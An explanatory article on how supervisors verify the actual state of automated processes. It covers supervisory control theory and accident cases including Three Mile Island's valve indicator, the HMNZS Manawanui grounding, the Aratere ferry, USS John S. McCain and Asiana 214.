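# How human supervisors confirm what an automated controller has actually done

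## What does it mean to confirm what a controller did?

An automatic controller is a device or program that brings a process to a desired condition and keeps it there. Examples include a thermostat, an aircraft's autopilot, and the regulator that keeps the pressure steady in a gas main. A controller usually has a human supervisor, who sets the goal, watches, and steps in when needed. Supervisors often work at a distance from the process and know it mainly through screens, lamps and alarms, so they may not notice when what happens differs from what they told the machine to do. In several serious accidents, the supervisor's instruction was sent and the display looked right, but the instructed action had not happened.

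Suppose a supervisor wants a water tank filled to two metres by morning. A small computer, the controller, compares the water level with the target and opens or closes an inlet valve. The actuator, here the motor that turns the valve, physically carries out commands. A sensor measures a quantity, here the water level, and feedback is that measurement sent back to the person or device that determines the next action. The mode is the setting that determines which rules the controller follows and which commands it accepts. In automatic mode, this controller adjusts the valve according to the water level. In manual mode, it leaves the valve where the supervisor last set it, and entering a new target has no effect.

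The commanded state is the condition the instructions call for, such as "valve open". The actual state is what the valve and the water are doing. Confirmation means establishing the actual state from evidence that would have looked different if the command had failed. A lamp wired to the "open" button lights up whether or not the valve moves, so it confirms nothing about the valve. A dipstick that is wet to a higher level than before does confirm that water went in. The dipstick is also independent evidence, because its measurement does not pass through the controller, sensor or wiring in doubt.

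Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, argues that people cannot supervise an automated system if all their information comes from that system, and describes a case from June 1980. A failed chip in a message-formatting device changed zeros to twos in a routine count of incoming missiles, and US command headquarters received warning of a major nuclear attack. Officers contacted the warning sensors directly, learned that the sensors had detected nothing, and cancelled the alert. The false warning recurred three days later. The officers could not have caught the error if the computer had been their only source of information about the sensors.

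### Supervisory control

The usual account of this division of labour comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, Sheridan (1984) describes a person who interprets events with a computer's help and gives subgoals to a computer, which then works towards them automatically. The computer controls the process in a fast inner loop, for example by reading a level, adjusting a valve and reading the level again. In a slower outer loop, the person sees some of the measurements and changes the goals.

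Sheridan's best-known list, quoted in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019), gives the supervisor five jobs. For the tank, planning is deciding that two metres will last the day. Teaching, or instructing, is entering the target. Monitoring is watching the level climb, and intervening is changing the target or shutting the valve by hand. Learning is noticing that the tank fills slowly in summer and starting earlier next time. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) describes two loops in this scheme before adapting it to programmers who supervise AI coding agents. A short loop leads from intervening back to teaching, and a longer one leads through learning back to planning.

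The 1984 version had six jobs. The extra one was discovering when the machine "fails or completes its task", which the later list includes under monitoring. A list from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) also has six, but its extra job is diagnosis. The 1984 division has some merit, because a supervisor can watch a screen attentively and still not know whether the task is done if the screen shows only what the controller has sent.

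People are also poor at monitoring for long stretches. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that attention drifts, that people get used to anomalies, and that close watching defeats the purpose of automating. The same paper describes Sheridan's framework as built for physical systems with clear ground truth, which is only half right. The water does have a definite height, but Sheridan used separate symbols for the true state of a process and the measured state, which is the one the supervisor gets, and he remarked that the true state can be known only by experiment.

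### The chain from instruction to result

A supervisor who wants two metres of water depends on a chain of steps: the intention, the command sent, the command received, any override by a protective system, the actuator's movement, the response of the process, and the outcome wanted. Any step can fail even if the one before it succeeded. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook on hazard analysis, follow much the same path to look for places where it can break.

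The first error can occur before the command is sent, when the supervisor types 20 instead of 2.0 or selects the neighbouring tank. Reading the entry back against the written plan catches this. Signals from the equipment probably will not, because they look normal when a controller fills the wrong tank as instructed. Once the command is sent, a log entry or lit button shows only that it was sent, not that it arrived. The log would look the same if a cable had been cut or the message lost.

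To confirm that a command was received, the supervisor needs evidence from the receiving end, such as an acknowledgement from the valve's drive unit or a voltage at its terminals. A protective system may still block a command that was received. For example, the tank might have a float switch near the rim that holds the inlet valve shut whenever it registers "full". If the float sticks in that position, the valve stays shut even when the tank is empty. The log shows that the command was sent and the drive unit shows that it was received, so the supervisor also needs an indication that a block is active and which one it is.

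Leveson and Thomas describe a 2012 accident in Moscow involving a Tupolev's thrust reversers. Reversers slow an aircraft after touchdown but are dangerous in the air, so software locks them until sensors detect that the aircraft is on the ground. When the Tupolev landed softly in a crosswind, the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, and the reversers stayed locked. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. This drove the aircraft forward into a highway embankment.

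A blocked command can also remain active and take effect when the block is removed. Leveson recounts a test on a B-1A bomber in which an engineer in the cockpit commanded the weapons bay door to close while a mechanic working on the door had a mechanical inhibit in place. The door didn't move, but the command remained active. Several hours later, when the maintenance was finished and the inhibit was removed, the door closed and killed the mechanic. When a command fails, someone therefore has to check whether it is still active.

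The natural evidence that the actuator moved is a switch that the valve trips at the end of its travel. If the switch is mounted on the motor, it shows only that the motor turned, which can happen with a broken stem while the valve stays shut. Mounted on the part that opens, it shows that the valve is open, but no water will flow if the pipe is dry. Evidence of flow has to come from the process, through a flow meter in the pipe or a rising level in the tank. Even then, the intended result may not follow. Leveson and Thomas imagine an aircraft whose brakes receive the command and grip, but which does not slow down because its wheels are skimming over a wet runway. Similarly, water can flow into a tank with an open drain without the level reaching two metres by morning. Only a level reading at the target, preferably checked with the dipstick, confirms the outcome.

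Evidence from the last link is usually the most valuable, since the outcome is what anybody wanted, but a supervisor should not rely on it alone because it is slow and less specific. Suppose the tank has a floor of ten square metres and the inlet passes 100 litres a minute. The level then rises one centimetre a minute, so a gauge that resolves two centimetres takes two minutes to show any change, while a switch on the valve shows one as soon as the valve has finished moving. Leveson and Thomas include cases in which a process responds as if a command had arrived when none had. Similarly, a leak through a second inlet would raise the level even if the first valve were jammed shut. The rising water therefore confirms that the tank is filling but not that the valve works, which the supervisor may badly need to know when it is time to close it.

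### Beliefs about the process

Leveson uses the idea of a process model to explain why people and machines sometimes act on a wrong picture of the process they control. Every controller, human or automatic, needs a model of how the quantities in the process should relate, what their current values are, and how they can change. A thermostat's model is little more than the current temperature and the target. A person's is a mental model built from training and experience. Controllers choose their commands based on the model, and only feedback keeps it consistent with the process. When the two differ, a command that is sensible according to the model may be dangerous.

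A controller's model commonly diverges from the actual state when it is updated from commands alone. Suppose the tank has no gauge, and the controller calculates the water level by adding sixty centimetres for each hour the inlet is open. If grit in the valve reduces the flow to nine-tenths of its proper rate, then after three one-hour fillings, starting from empty, the stored figure is 180 centimetres but the actual level is 162. Every entry in the command record is correct, and the record would be the same if the valve were clean, so studying it cannot reveal the shortfall. The error also carries over, because each new calculation starts from the stored figure. A supervisor who reasons "I opened it at noon, so it must be nearly full" is doing the same calculation and can be wrong in the same way.

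Leveson and Thomas describe a common flaw in control programs, which is to assume that earlier commands succeeded, especially when there is no feedback to show otherwise. Leveson's example is a mobile robot that services heat-shield tiles and must extend its stabiliser legs before its arm, or it may topple. If the program sends "extend legs", waits a suitable time and then assumes the legs are extended, a jammed leg goes unnoticed until the arm moves. She recommends feedback that shows the effect of each command on the process. She also recommends that, after a start or restart, the program treat such values as "unknown" until it receives new measurements. This is good advice for people too, but it is harder for them to follow because someone who has just pressed a button rarely feels unsure of the result.

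Feedback helps only if someone takes it in. Baxter (2000), in *State Misinterpretation in Flight Crew Behaviour*, searched expert pilots' reports in NASA's aviation incident database for cases in which a crew misunderstood the situation. In the two most common sequences, the crew missed an observation while distracted by a competing task, or communication between the crew and air traffic control failed. Pilots file these reports voluntarily, so the reports are better evidence of how such errors unfold than of how often they occur.

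### The Air Force relief valve

Leveson gives the example of an accident in a US Air Force system that could build up dangerous pressure. An operator could open a relief valve, and the designers had added a second valve in case the first one failed. When the operator commanded the primary valve to open, the position indicator and the "open" light both came on, but the valve had not opened. The operator therefore left the backup valve closed, and the system exploded.

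Investigators found that the indicator circuit responded to power at the valve, not to the valve's position. Leveson concludes that the lights showed only that someone had pushed the button. Power at the valve is also evidence that the command had arrived, but the lights were labelled as if they showed that the valve had moved. The operator's belief was reasonable given the display, which would have looked the same whether or not the valve had moved. A similar flaw contributed to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

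The design had undergone an extensive probabilistic risk assessment, a calculation that combines the failure chances of components, which correctly found that both valves were unlikely to fail together. If, for illustration, each valve sticks once in a thousand demands, independently of the other, then both stick once in a million. But the backup opened only if the operator knew that the primary had stuck, and the lights did not show that. The chance of getting no relief was therefore about one in a thousand, roughly what it would have been with no backup. Leveson notes that nobody could have put a probability on the wiring error beforehand, and that anyone who had spotted it should have rewired the light instead of assigning the error a probability.

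### What "high-consequence" adds

Some errors do little harm, such as overfilling a water tank and wetting the floor. Sheridan wrote when computer advisers had mostly been used for unhurried work such as geological prospecting. He singled out nuclear plants and gas-well blowouts as settings that combine time pressure, risks to human safety and large sums of money. Such work is high-consequence because errors do serious damage, develop quickly and are hard to undo.

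If the tank held a toxic liquid and filled ten times as fast, the level would rise ten centimetres a minute. A supervisor who commanded the valve to close with twenty centimetres to spare would have two minutes before a spill if the command failed. The gauge could show the continued rise within about twelve seconds, but a supervisor who checked it only every five minutes might well see it after the spill, when the reading would be useful mainly for investigating what happened. Confirmation has to arrive while there is still time to shut a second valve, and the stakes justify a position switch that would be an extravagance on a garden tank.

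## What went wrong with the valve light at Three Mile Island?

Three Mile Island is a nuclear power station near Middletown, Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve on its second reactor opened automatically to let off excess pressure, then stuck open after it was signaled to close. As with the Air Force relief valve, the light on the control panel indicated the electrical signal, not the valve's actual position. The operators thought the valve was shut, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

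The accident released little radioactive iodine into the environment, but it severely damaged the reactor. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) estimated that the metal cladding had failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods. It estimated that the accident would cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the owners could repair the plant, and more if they could not. The Commission concluded that the equipment failures would have caused only a minor incident if people had responded correctly.

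### The first minutes

In a reactor of this type, pumps drive water through the core at a pressure high enough to keep it from boiling. The hot water then passes through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, the feedwater, into the steam that turns the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer connects to the reactor's water circuit and holds water under a cushion of steam, which the plant uses to regulate the circuit's pressure. The relief valve sits on top of the pressurizer and discharges through a pipe into a drain tank on the floor of the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. Operators can close a block valve between the pressurizer and the relief valve if the relief valve sticks.

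At 36 seconds past 4 a.m., with the plant at 97 percent power, the feedwater pumps stopped. The reactor water could no longer shed heat as usual, so it warmed and expanded, raising the pressure to 2,255 pounds per square inch, 100 above normal. The relief valve opened, as designed. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. Radioactive material in the fuel still gave off about 6 percent as much heat as before, enough to wreck the core if the water no longer covered it.

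At 13 seconds, the pressure fell to 2,205 pounds per square inch, the point at which the relief valve should have closed. The power holding the valve open shut off and the light went out, but the valve stayed open.

One second later an operator noted correctly that the emergency feedwater pumps had started, but a closed valve on each of the two lines kept the water from the steam generators. Two lights on the panel correctly showed that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the crew missed the other. Craig Faust, a control room operator, found and opened the valves eight minutes into the accident. Investigators judged that the delay had no significant effect on the outcome, although it distracted the crew. *Root causes of the Three Mile Island accident* (Rosztoczy, 2019) raises the possibility that it did more harm. Without feedwater the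 reactor heated up faster, which may have forced water as well as steam through the relief valve and helped to jam it.

### What the light measured

Electric power opened the relief valve, and cutting the power was supposed to let it close. The light came on and went off with the power. When it went out, the operators could tell that the control system was no longer commanding the valve to open, but not whether the valve had jammed open. The President's Commission found that the operators relied on the light and did not heed other indications that the valve was open.

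Rosztoczy, who had run safety analysis at a rival reactor designer before joining the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the light to a history of sticking valves. Relief valves had already failed to close seven times at plants designed by Babcock & Wilcox, the company that supplied this reactor. The steam generators in these plants held relatively little water, so the plants reacted quickly to disturbances and the relief valves opened often, which gave them more chances to stick. The response to those seven failures was to install an indicator light rather than modify or replace the valve.

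Rosztoczy says this light showed a signal sent to the block valve, but the Commission found that it showed the signal sent to the relief valve. The Commission is the better authority, since its staff took more than 150 depositions within months of the accident. In both accounts, the light showed a signal, and the control room had no direct indication of the relief valve's position.

The designers could use such a light because they had not classified the relief valve as safety-related, which would have subjected it to reliability requirements and tests under accident conditions. They reasoned that operators could always close the block valve. Rosztoczy objects that this made the block valve essential to safety, so it needed either to close automatically or to have reliable position indication that told operators when to close it. The plant had neither. The purchase order for the relief valve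 also did not require it to close after passing water or a mixture of water and steam, and the manufacturer said after the accident that the valve was not qualified to do so.

### Why the rising water level misled the crew

The operators judged how much water was in the reactor from the water level in the pressurizer. This works during normal operation because the only steam in the circuit is the cushion at the top of the pressurizer. If the pressurizer has water in it, the rest of the circuit must be full.

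The level began to rise 48 seconds into the accident. At first this did mean that water was accumulating, because the operators had turned on an extra pump that was adding more than the valve was losing. At two minutes the pressure had dropped so far that two emergency pumps, the high pressure injection system, started automatically, adding about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) a minute. The level kept climbing. The operators had been trained never to let the plant "go solid", which means filling the whole circuit with water, because pressure is hard to control without the steam cushion. About two and a half minutes after the injection pumps started, the operator Edward Frederick shut one down and cut the flow of the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He later testified that the rapid rise in level had led him to believe the injection was excessive.

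At five and a half minutes the pressure was so low that water in the circuit began to boil. Steam takes up far more room than the water it comes from, so the bubbles pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer. If, to use invented figures, the circuit had lost 3,000 gallons of water in total and steam bubbles outside the pressurizer filled 4,000 gallons of space, the pressurizer would hold 1,000 gallons more than at the start. Its gauge would show a gain although the reactor was losing water. In Babcock & Wilcox plants, a dip in the pipe to the pressurizer also helped to hold the level up by keeping steam out.

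The gauge was accurate to within about 4 percent, so a more accurate one would not have helped. The operators mistakenly inferred the amount of water in the rest of the circuit from the level in one tank. Because of this, they also began draining water from the circuit through the let-down system.

About 32,000 gallons (121,000 litres), more than a third of the system's capacity, escaped through the relief valve and the let-down system in the first 100 minutes, an average of 320 gallons a minute. The injection pumps had been adding about three times that much until Frederick cut their flow to less than a third of the rate of loss. The President's Commission concluded that full injection would have prevented core damage even with the valve stuck open.

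Pressure that keeps falling while the pressurizer level rises points to a leak at the top of the pressurizer, but nobody had taught the crew this. Rosztoczy explains that designers had calculated the effects of pipe breaks down to an opening of about 0.1 square feet. The results grew milder as the breaks got smaller, and the computer runs were long and expensive, so the designers assumed the trend continued. The relief valve's opening was about 2 square inches, roughly a seventh of the smallest break they had analysed. They had not analysed any break at the top of the pressurizer either. The trend reverses for very small breaks, and the core can be uncovered while the pressurizer still reads high. Because the analysis left out this accident, the training simulator did too, and instructors told operators always to rely on the pressurizer level.

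### The evidence the crew explained away

The pipe that carried the relief valve's discharge to the drain tank had a temperature sensor. One emergency procedure gave 200°F (93°C) as the sign of an open relief valve, and another required operators to close the block valve at 130°F (54°C). But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time before the accident, and the logged temperature was about 198°F (92°C) during normal operation. Because the pipe was usually that hot, the crew had learned to disregard both thresholds.

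During the accident the recorded temperature reached 285°F (141°C). William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered readings of around 230°F and attributed them to leftover heat, since the valve had opened and the pipe would need time to cool. This explanation was reasonable for the first few minutes, when the pipe would have been hot whether or not the valve had closed. It became weaker with every later reading, because a pipe behind a closed valve cools down. The crew needed to compare readings over time and work out how long leftover heat could explain them.

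Water and steam from the valve filled the drain tank and spilled over. At 4:11 a.m. an alarm signalled high water in the containment sump, the pit that collects leaks, and at 4:15 a safety disc on the drain tank burst. Soon afterwards someone in the neighbouring auxiliary building phoned Frederick to say that an instrument there showed more than six feet of water in the sump. Frederick checked the control room computer and got the same reading. He did not know where the water had come from and thought it might be radioactive, so he recommended stopping the pumps that were moving it out of the containment building. He had checked the reading properly and acted on it sensibly, but he did not connect the water with the relief valve.

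The crew treated other signs much the same way. When the temperature and pressure in the containment building rose, they turned on its coolers and fans. At 4:20 a.m. the neutron detectors gave unusually high counts because steam was displacing water in the core, but the operators did not recognise what the counts meant. Shortly after 5:00 the main coolant pumps began to shake violently because they were pumping steam along with water. The operators feared the pumps would be damaged, so they shut down two at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41, which stopped the forced flow of water through the core.

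The control room made it hard to put these signs together. The President's Commission found that some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. More than 100 alarms sounded early in the accident, and the operators had no way to pick out the important ones. Faust said afterwards, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed. Several instruments went off scale. A recorder left over from the plant's start-up tests preserved a great deal of data, but it was useful mainly to the investigators.

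At about 6 a.m., managers discussed the plant on a conference call. Leland Rogers, the reactor supplier's representative at the site, asked whether the block valve was shut. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, did not know and sent someone to find out. The operators closed the valve at 6:22. It is unclear whose idea this was, since Frederick testified both that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested it and that the crew had run out of other ideas.

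The pressure then began to rise. This finally confirmed that the relief valve had been open, because closing the block valve would have changed little if the relief valve had already been shut. The crew could have made the same test in the first few minutes and reopened the block valve if nothing happened. By 6:22 it was too late to save the core, whose top was already out of the water. Stopping the leak did not replace the lost water, and the crew did not restore high injection flow until about 7:20, when they ran it for only 18 minutes.

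### The warning from Davis-Besse

A relief valve had stuck open in much the same way in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. As at Three Mile Island, the pressure fell, the pressurizer level rose, and the operators interfered with the injection pumps, apparently because the level was rising. They closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, and the incident had no serious consequences.

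Davis-Besse was also running at only 9 percent power. The heat that fuel gives off after shutdown depends on the power the reactor had been running at. If both reactors had been running steadily beforehand, the fuel at Three Mile Island would have produced nearly eleven times as much heat as the fuel at Davis-Besse. The earlier crew had a shorter leak and, because the fuel produced less heat, much more time before the water boiled away. The lack of harm at Davis-Besse was therefore poor evidence that the same mistakes would be harmless at full power.

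Several people saw this problem before the accident. According to the President's Commission, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote an internal memorandum 13 months earlier warning that it was quite possible, perhaps probable, that the same event at full power would have uncovered the core. The engineer urged the company to send operators clear instructions. In January 1978 an NRC official warned that operators were likely to make this error. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large electricity producer, analysed the combination of rising level and falling pressure and sent the work to Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety.

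None of this reached the people running Three Mile Island. The supplier and the regulator had both investigated Davis-Besse, but neither told the utilities what operators should do in such an event. The Commission blames a "mindset" in which regulators and industry concentrated on equipment and very large pipe ruptures, and assumed that a plant that could survive those could survive anything smaller. Rosztoczy adds that designers applying for licences included the same analyses as earlier applications, and that NRC reviewers discouraged one another from spending time on areas that earlier reviews had skipped. This helps explain why three competing American designers all failed to analyse a stuck-open relief valve.

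### The regulator's remedy

After the accident, the NRC required every operating plant and every applicant for an operating licence to show in the control room whether the relief and safety valves on the reactor's water circuit were actually open. The NRC's *Task II.D* summarises this requirement, known as item II.D.3. The detailed version, in NUREG-0737 (1980), accepted either a signal from a reliable valve-position detector or a reliable indication of flow in the discharge pipe, together with an alarm. The NRC later added the requirement to its regulations at 10 CFR 50.34(f).

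A position detector and a flow indicator can fail in different ways. A flow indicator may respond to a leak that operators already tolerate. The temperature sensor on the discharge pipe, a crude flow indicator, failed for this reason. A small leak elsewhere does not affect a position detector, so a plant with both devices would be better protected than a plant with only one.

According to its *Issue 70*, the NRC also required block valves to be able to close when a relief valve sticks open, since an accurate light is of little use if the block valve then fails. The industry's research institute tested relief valves extensively under the new rules, but at the time of that review it had done only limited testing of block valves.

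In other parts of NUREG-0737, the NRC required a continuous display of the water level in the containment building, from the bottom of the sump upwards, and a clear indication of whether the core was receiving enough cooling. This indication had to cover every stage from normal operation to a completely uncovered core and give advance warning. It had to respond to inadequate cooling from various causes, which the pressurizer level had not done, and it must not give a false indication because of an unrelated event, as the temperature of the leaking discharge pipe had.

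### How much the light explains

The light explains a good deal about why the leak lasted so long. The relief valve was the obvious place to look because it had just opened, but the dark light seemed to show that it had closed again. Zewe could then attribute the hot pipe to leftover heat, and Frederick could treat the water in the sump as coming from an unknown source. With an accurate indication, the crew would probably have closed the block valve within minutes, although people can miss accurate lights too, as happened with the emergency feedwater lights.

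The valve light is less convincing as an explanation of why the crew cut back the injection, the decision that destroyed the core. The operators believed that the circuit was nearly full because of the pressurizer level and their training, not because of the light. Knowing that the valve was open might have changed their minds. But if a pipe at the top of the pressurizer had cracked instead, there would have been no valve light to mislead them, and the rising level could still have led them to cut back the injection.

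The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but argued that operator error, which other investigations had named as the fundamental cause, did not explain why they turned it down. It pointed to training that prepared them for normal running but not for serious accidents, to confusing procedures, and to the unheeded warnings. The procedure for a stuck-open relief valve did not mention that the reactor would keep losing coolant until someone closed the block valve. The Commission called the basic problems "people-related", by which it meant the organisations that built, ran and regulated the plant as well as the crew on shift.

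Rosztoczy puts more weight on design and names two root causes: the failure to treat the relief and block valves as safety equipment, and the failure to analyse a stuck-open valve. Rosztoczy argues that correcting the first would have prevented the accident and that correcting the second would have led the operators to end it quickly. The second claim is more persuasive because the missing analysis explains the misleading training and the gap in the simulator, which the light cannot. But an analysis would have helped only if its results had reached the operators, and the lessons of Davis-Besse had not reached them. The Commission's broader explanation therefore seems better, with the light as the main reason that a leak the crew could have stopped from the control room went on for more than two hours.

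## How do supervisors lose track of which controller is acting?

Supervisors can make errors as serious as those at Three Mile Island, where a valve had failed, even when every part works as designed. Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which controller has authority over a process or which rules that controller is following. In a mild example, a supervisor enters a new target for the water tank, forgetting that its controller is in manual mode, and will probably blame the valve when the new target has no effect.

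An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its supervisor did not expect, or fails to do something the supervisor did expect. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how airline pilots work with cockpit computers, did much to establish the term. The misunderstanding behind the surprise usually starts earlier. A pilot can be wrong about an autopilot's mode for several minutes without noticing, as long as the actual mode and the one the pilot has in mind would both keep the aircraft flying straight.

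These surprises arise in at least three ways. Sometimes a command has no effect because another controller is engaged, sometimes the mode changes without the supervisor selecting it, and sometimes an automatic function acts on the process without appearing on any display. A supervisor can discover an engaged controller by checking the mode, and a changed mode by looking at the right display at the right time, but cannot discover an undisplayed function by watching the displays more closely.

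### The grounding of HMNZS Manawanui

On 5 October 2024, HMNZS Manawanui, a survey and diving ship of the Royal New Zealand Navy, was mapping uncharted water beside a reef off Upolu, in Samoa. It ran onto the reef just before 18:18 and sank the next day, after all 75 people on board had abandoned it. A naval court of inquiry reconstructed the last minutes from the ship's voyage data recorder. Its findings were published in April 2025 as the New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry*.

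The ship had two azimuth thrusters at the stern, which are propellers on swivelling pods that both drive and steer it. When the ship was "in hand", the navy's term for manual control, the officer of the watch set the angle and power of the thrusters from the bridge. On autopilot, the control system steered to hold a heading, and moving the bridge controls did not change course. The Court could tell the two modes apart on the recording because both thrusters moved when the ship was in hand, whereas on autopilot the port thruster stayed in line with the ship and the starboard one steered.

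The crew had been switching between hand steering and autopilot all evening. They turned by hand at 18:04, were back on autopilot by 18:06, and turned by hand again at 18:11 onto a heading of 340°, which pointed at the reef. At about 18:13 the ship was on autopilot again.

At 18:14:47 the officer moved both controls to turn right, away from the reef, but the thrusters did not follow. Over the next minute or so the officer increased the ordered angle to 90° and the power from 40 percent to about 75 percent, then told a colleague overseeing the survey that there was "no steering to starboard". They tried a bow thruster. At 18:16:43 the officer ordered both main thrusters astern, and by 18:17:00 the controls were at full power. The recorder shows that the actual angle clearly differed from the ordered one and that both thrusters were still pushing the ship ahead.

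The orders to change the thrusters' angle had no effect, but the orders for more power apparently did. An officer who believes the thrusters are pointing astern will naturally add power if the ship does not slow down, and here the extra power drove it faster towards the reef. Its speed rose from about 6 knots to about 10.7 when it hit, and it covered the last half nautical mile in about three minutes instead of the five it would have taken at 6 knots.

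The officer concluded that the thrusters had failed and reported this to the commanding officer, who reached the bridge 39 seconds before the grounding. The crew kept to this diagnosis for a long time. After the ship struck, they shut the engines down, tried the backup controls, got no response and dropped both anchors. At 18:27:34 somebody asked about taking the ship out of "auto". They did so six seconds later and soon had control of the thrusters again, but the ship was by then stuck on the reef. It was almost ten minutes since the grounding and almost thirteen since the first order that failed.

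A thruster may not respond to an order because it is broken or because the autopilot is engaged, and the officer could not find out which by giving the same order more forcefully. The heading was a better clue, because the ship held 340° in a wind of 20 to 25 knots, and a ship that had lost its steering would probably have wandered. The best test, which takes seconds, was to switch off the autopilot and see whether a thruster moved.

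The navy already had this test in its checklist for a thruster failure on this ship, which the New Zealand Defence Force (2025) released in response to an information request. The first step is to take the ship in hand and test control of the thruster. If that fails, the next steps are to take all thrust off and, if necessary, press the emergency stop. Following the checklist would have rescued the crew, even though it was written for a fault they did not have, because the first step rules out the most common innocent explanation before anyone acts on the diagnosis. They would have had at least two minutes before the ship reached the reef if they had started the checklist when the officer first reported the problem.

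According to the New Zealand Defence Force, the direct causes were that the ship was heading towards land, the crew were no longer aware that the autopilot was on, and they misdiagnosed the problem and then did not use the checklist. The Court also found gaps in training. The officer of the watch held an endorsement for the ship without completing the required courses, and neither the colleague overseeing the survey nor the commanding officer held one. The crew had planned breakdown drills for that morning but did not run them because the reef was too close. The two officers had been discussing such drills about a minute before the first failed order, which may have made them more likely to think of a breakdown.

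### Controls that will not transfer, and controls that transfer by accident

Knowing which controller is acting does not help a supervisor much if they cannot take control from it. The ferry Aratere ran aground near Picton, New Zealand, on 21 June 2024 with 48 people on board, none of whom was hurt. New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission published its findings in *Maritime inquiry MO-2024-204* (2026).

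Before the accident, the ferry's autopilot was holding a course and would start the next programmed turn only when someone pressed a button marked "execute". The officer steering the passage pressed it, expecting a turn of 3° to the right. But the ship had passed that turning point 36 seconds earlier, and the system had automatically selected the next one, a turn of 34°. The ferry began the larger turn and headed for the shore.

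After 31 seconds the night master, who was in command, saw on the electronic chart that the ship was leaving its track. The master told the helmsperson to take the wheel and steer hard left, so it was clear at this point what was steering the ship. The helmsperson pressed the takeover button and turned the wheel, but the autopilot kept control. Another officer ran over and pressed the same button, which failed again, and the master tried from a different console.

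Three weeks earlier, the ferry had received a new steering control system that let control pass from one console to another only if their rudder commands were within 2° of each other. The autopilot was commanding a right turn, so a person at the wheel had to match that turn before taking over. Steering hard left, as anyone would with the shore approaching on the right, increased the mismatch. Holding the button down for five seconds forced the transfer to the wheel regardless of the mismatch, but neither the crew nor the company knew this. The crew had no training in either method and had made 83 crossings with the new system without needing them.

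USS John S. McCain, an American destroyer, had the opposite problem. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, it was overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the crowded Singapore Strait. The crew meant to move only engine control from the helm, where the ship was steered, to a second station called the lee helm, but they transferred the steering as well. The helmsman found that the controls no longer worked and believed the ship had lost its steering. The US National Transportation Safety Board explained in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* that steering was available throughout, but from the lee helm.

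The confusion extended to the engines. According to findings reprinted by the boating magazine PassageMaker, the lee helmsman slowed only the port throttle, so the starboard side pushed harder and swung the ship further to port. The rest of the bridge team missed the mismatch because they were not checking how the lee helmsman responded to orders. Sailors at an emergency steering position in the stern then briefly put the rudders to port as well. The destroyer turned into the tanker's path. Ten of the destroyer's sailors died and 48 were injured.

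The accidental transfer was possible because the ship was in a "backup manual" steering mode, which removed a safeguard against it. On the Aratere, a safeguard, the 2° rule, kept people from taking control when they urgently needed it. The rule presumably exists to stop the rudders from jumping when control changes hands, which is sensible in normal operation. Simply adding or removing safeguards would therefore reduce the risk of one kind of accident while increasing the risk of the other. A better arrangement would require a deliberate action for ordinary transfers but provide one emergency control that overrides everything else.

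The Aratere had two small levers on the centre console that were connected directly to the steering and bypassed the transfer rules. Someone engaged them about a minute after the master noticed the turn. The port rudder went hard left, and the ship was aground 44 seconds later.

### Asiana 214 and the mode annunciator

In aircraft, modes often change as a side effect of something else the pilot does. On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, was approaching San Francisco too high. The pilot flying selected a mode that made the aircraft start to climb, because a higher altitude was set on the panel. To counter the climb, the pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle, which normally moves these levers to keep the speed on target, then changed to a mode called HOLD. In this mode it stays on but leaves the levers where they are.

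The Asiana pilot expected the autothrottle to maintain the target speed of 137 knots. With the engines idling, the speed fell to just over 100 knots, and the aircraft struck a seawall short of the runway. Three passengers died. In its 2014 report, the National Transportation Safety Board cited the crew's mismanagement of the descent, the unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and a late decision to abandon the landing. It listed the automation's complexity and its inadequate description in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training as contributing factors.

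The cockpit did display the change on its flight mode annunciator. In airliners this is usually a strip along the top of each pilot's main flight display, showing the modes in force for thrust, for turning, and for climbing or descending. Pilots select these modes with buttons on a separate panel below the windscreen. Pressing a button only requests a mode, which may engage at once, wait until the aircraft reaches a certain height or radio beam, or not engage at all. The automation may also switch to another mode later without anyone touching the panel, for example when the aircraft levels off at its chosen altitude. A pilot who remembers pressing a button therefore knows which mode was requested, but has to read the annunciator to learn whether it engaged and is still in force.

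The annunciator is an improvement on a lamp that follows the button, but it shows only which rules are in force, and the pilot has to remember what those rules imply. The label HOLD makes this harder, because a pilot could easily take it to mean that the system is holding the speed. The annunciator also doesn't show whether the aircraft is doing what the mode requires, so pilots need the speed and altitude readings for that.

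In 2007 Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published a study of how well pilots keep track of the automation. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 airline pilots each flew a one-hour simulator flight that included events designed to test their grasp of it. The researchers recorded where the pilots looked and what they did, and examined how well they understood the system.

The pilots watched basic readings such as speed and altitude far more than the annunciator. They often failed to verify modes they had selected themselves or to notice changes the automation made. At other times they noticed the new mode but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. Inexperience is a poor explanation, because the crews were experienced and knew the aircraft type. The study is too small to give a rate for airline flying in general, but it makes the Asiana crew's error seem much less unusual.

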